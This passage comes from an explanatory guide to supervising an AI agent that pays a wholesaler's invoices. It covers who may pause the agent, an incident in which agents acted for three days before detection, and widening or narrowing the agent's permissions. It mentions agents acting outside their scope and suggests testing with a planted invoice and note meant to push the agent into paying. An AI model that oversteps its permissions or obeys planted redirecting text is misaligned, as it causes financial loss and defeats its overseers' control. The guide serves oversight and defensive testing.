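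Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent without waiting for proof. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, so a plan that covered only the response to an alert would have missed most of it.

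### When to widen the scope

Ramchurn and colleagues expect machines to take over more of the work where people can trust them to perform at a similar level and can always turn them off. The wholesaler should give the agent one new permission at a time, so that the wholesaler can tell which change caused a new problem. It should also recalculate how much a check saves. For example, the failure rate may have fallen to 1 per cent and the manager may have stopped checking. If she then raises the payment limit to $10,000 and a wrong payment loses that much, a check saves $80 again, and she should resume checking.

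A model update is a reason to narrow the scope again. So is any action outside the scope, even a harmless one, because OpenAI's early signs in May also looked minor.

The agent's record should include days when things went wrong, because handling 1,000 ordinary invoices well shows little about what the agent does when it gets stuck. *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends testing what happens when a task is blocked, a tool fails, or someone plants text meant to redirect the agent. Before raising the limit, the manager could slip in an invoice that matches no order, with a note that payment is due today, and see whether the agent asks her about it or finds a way to pay.
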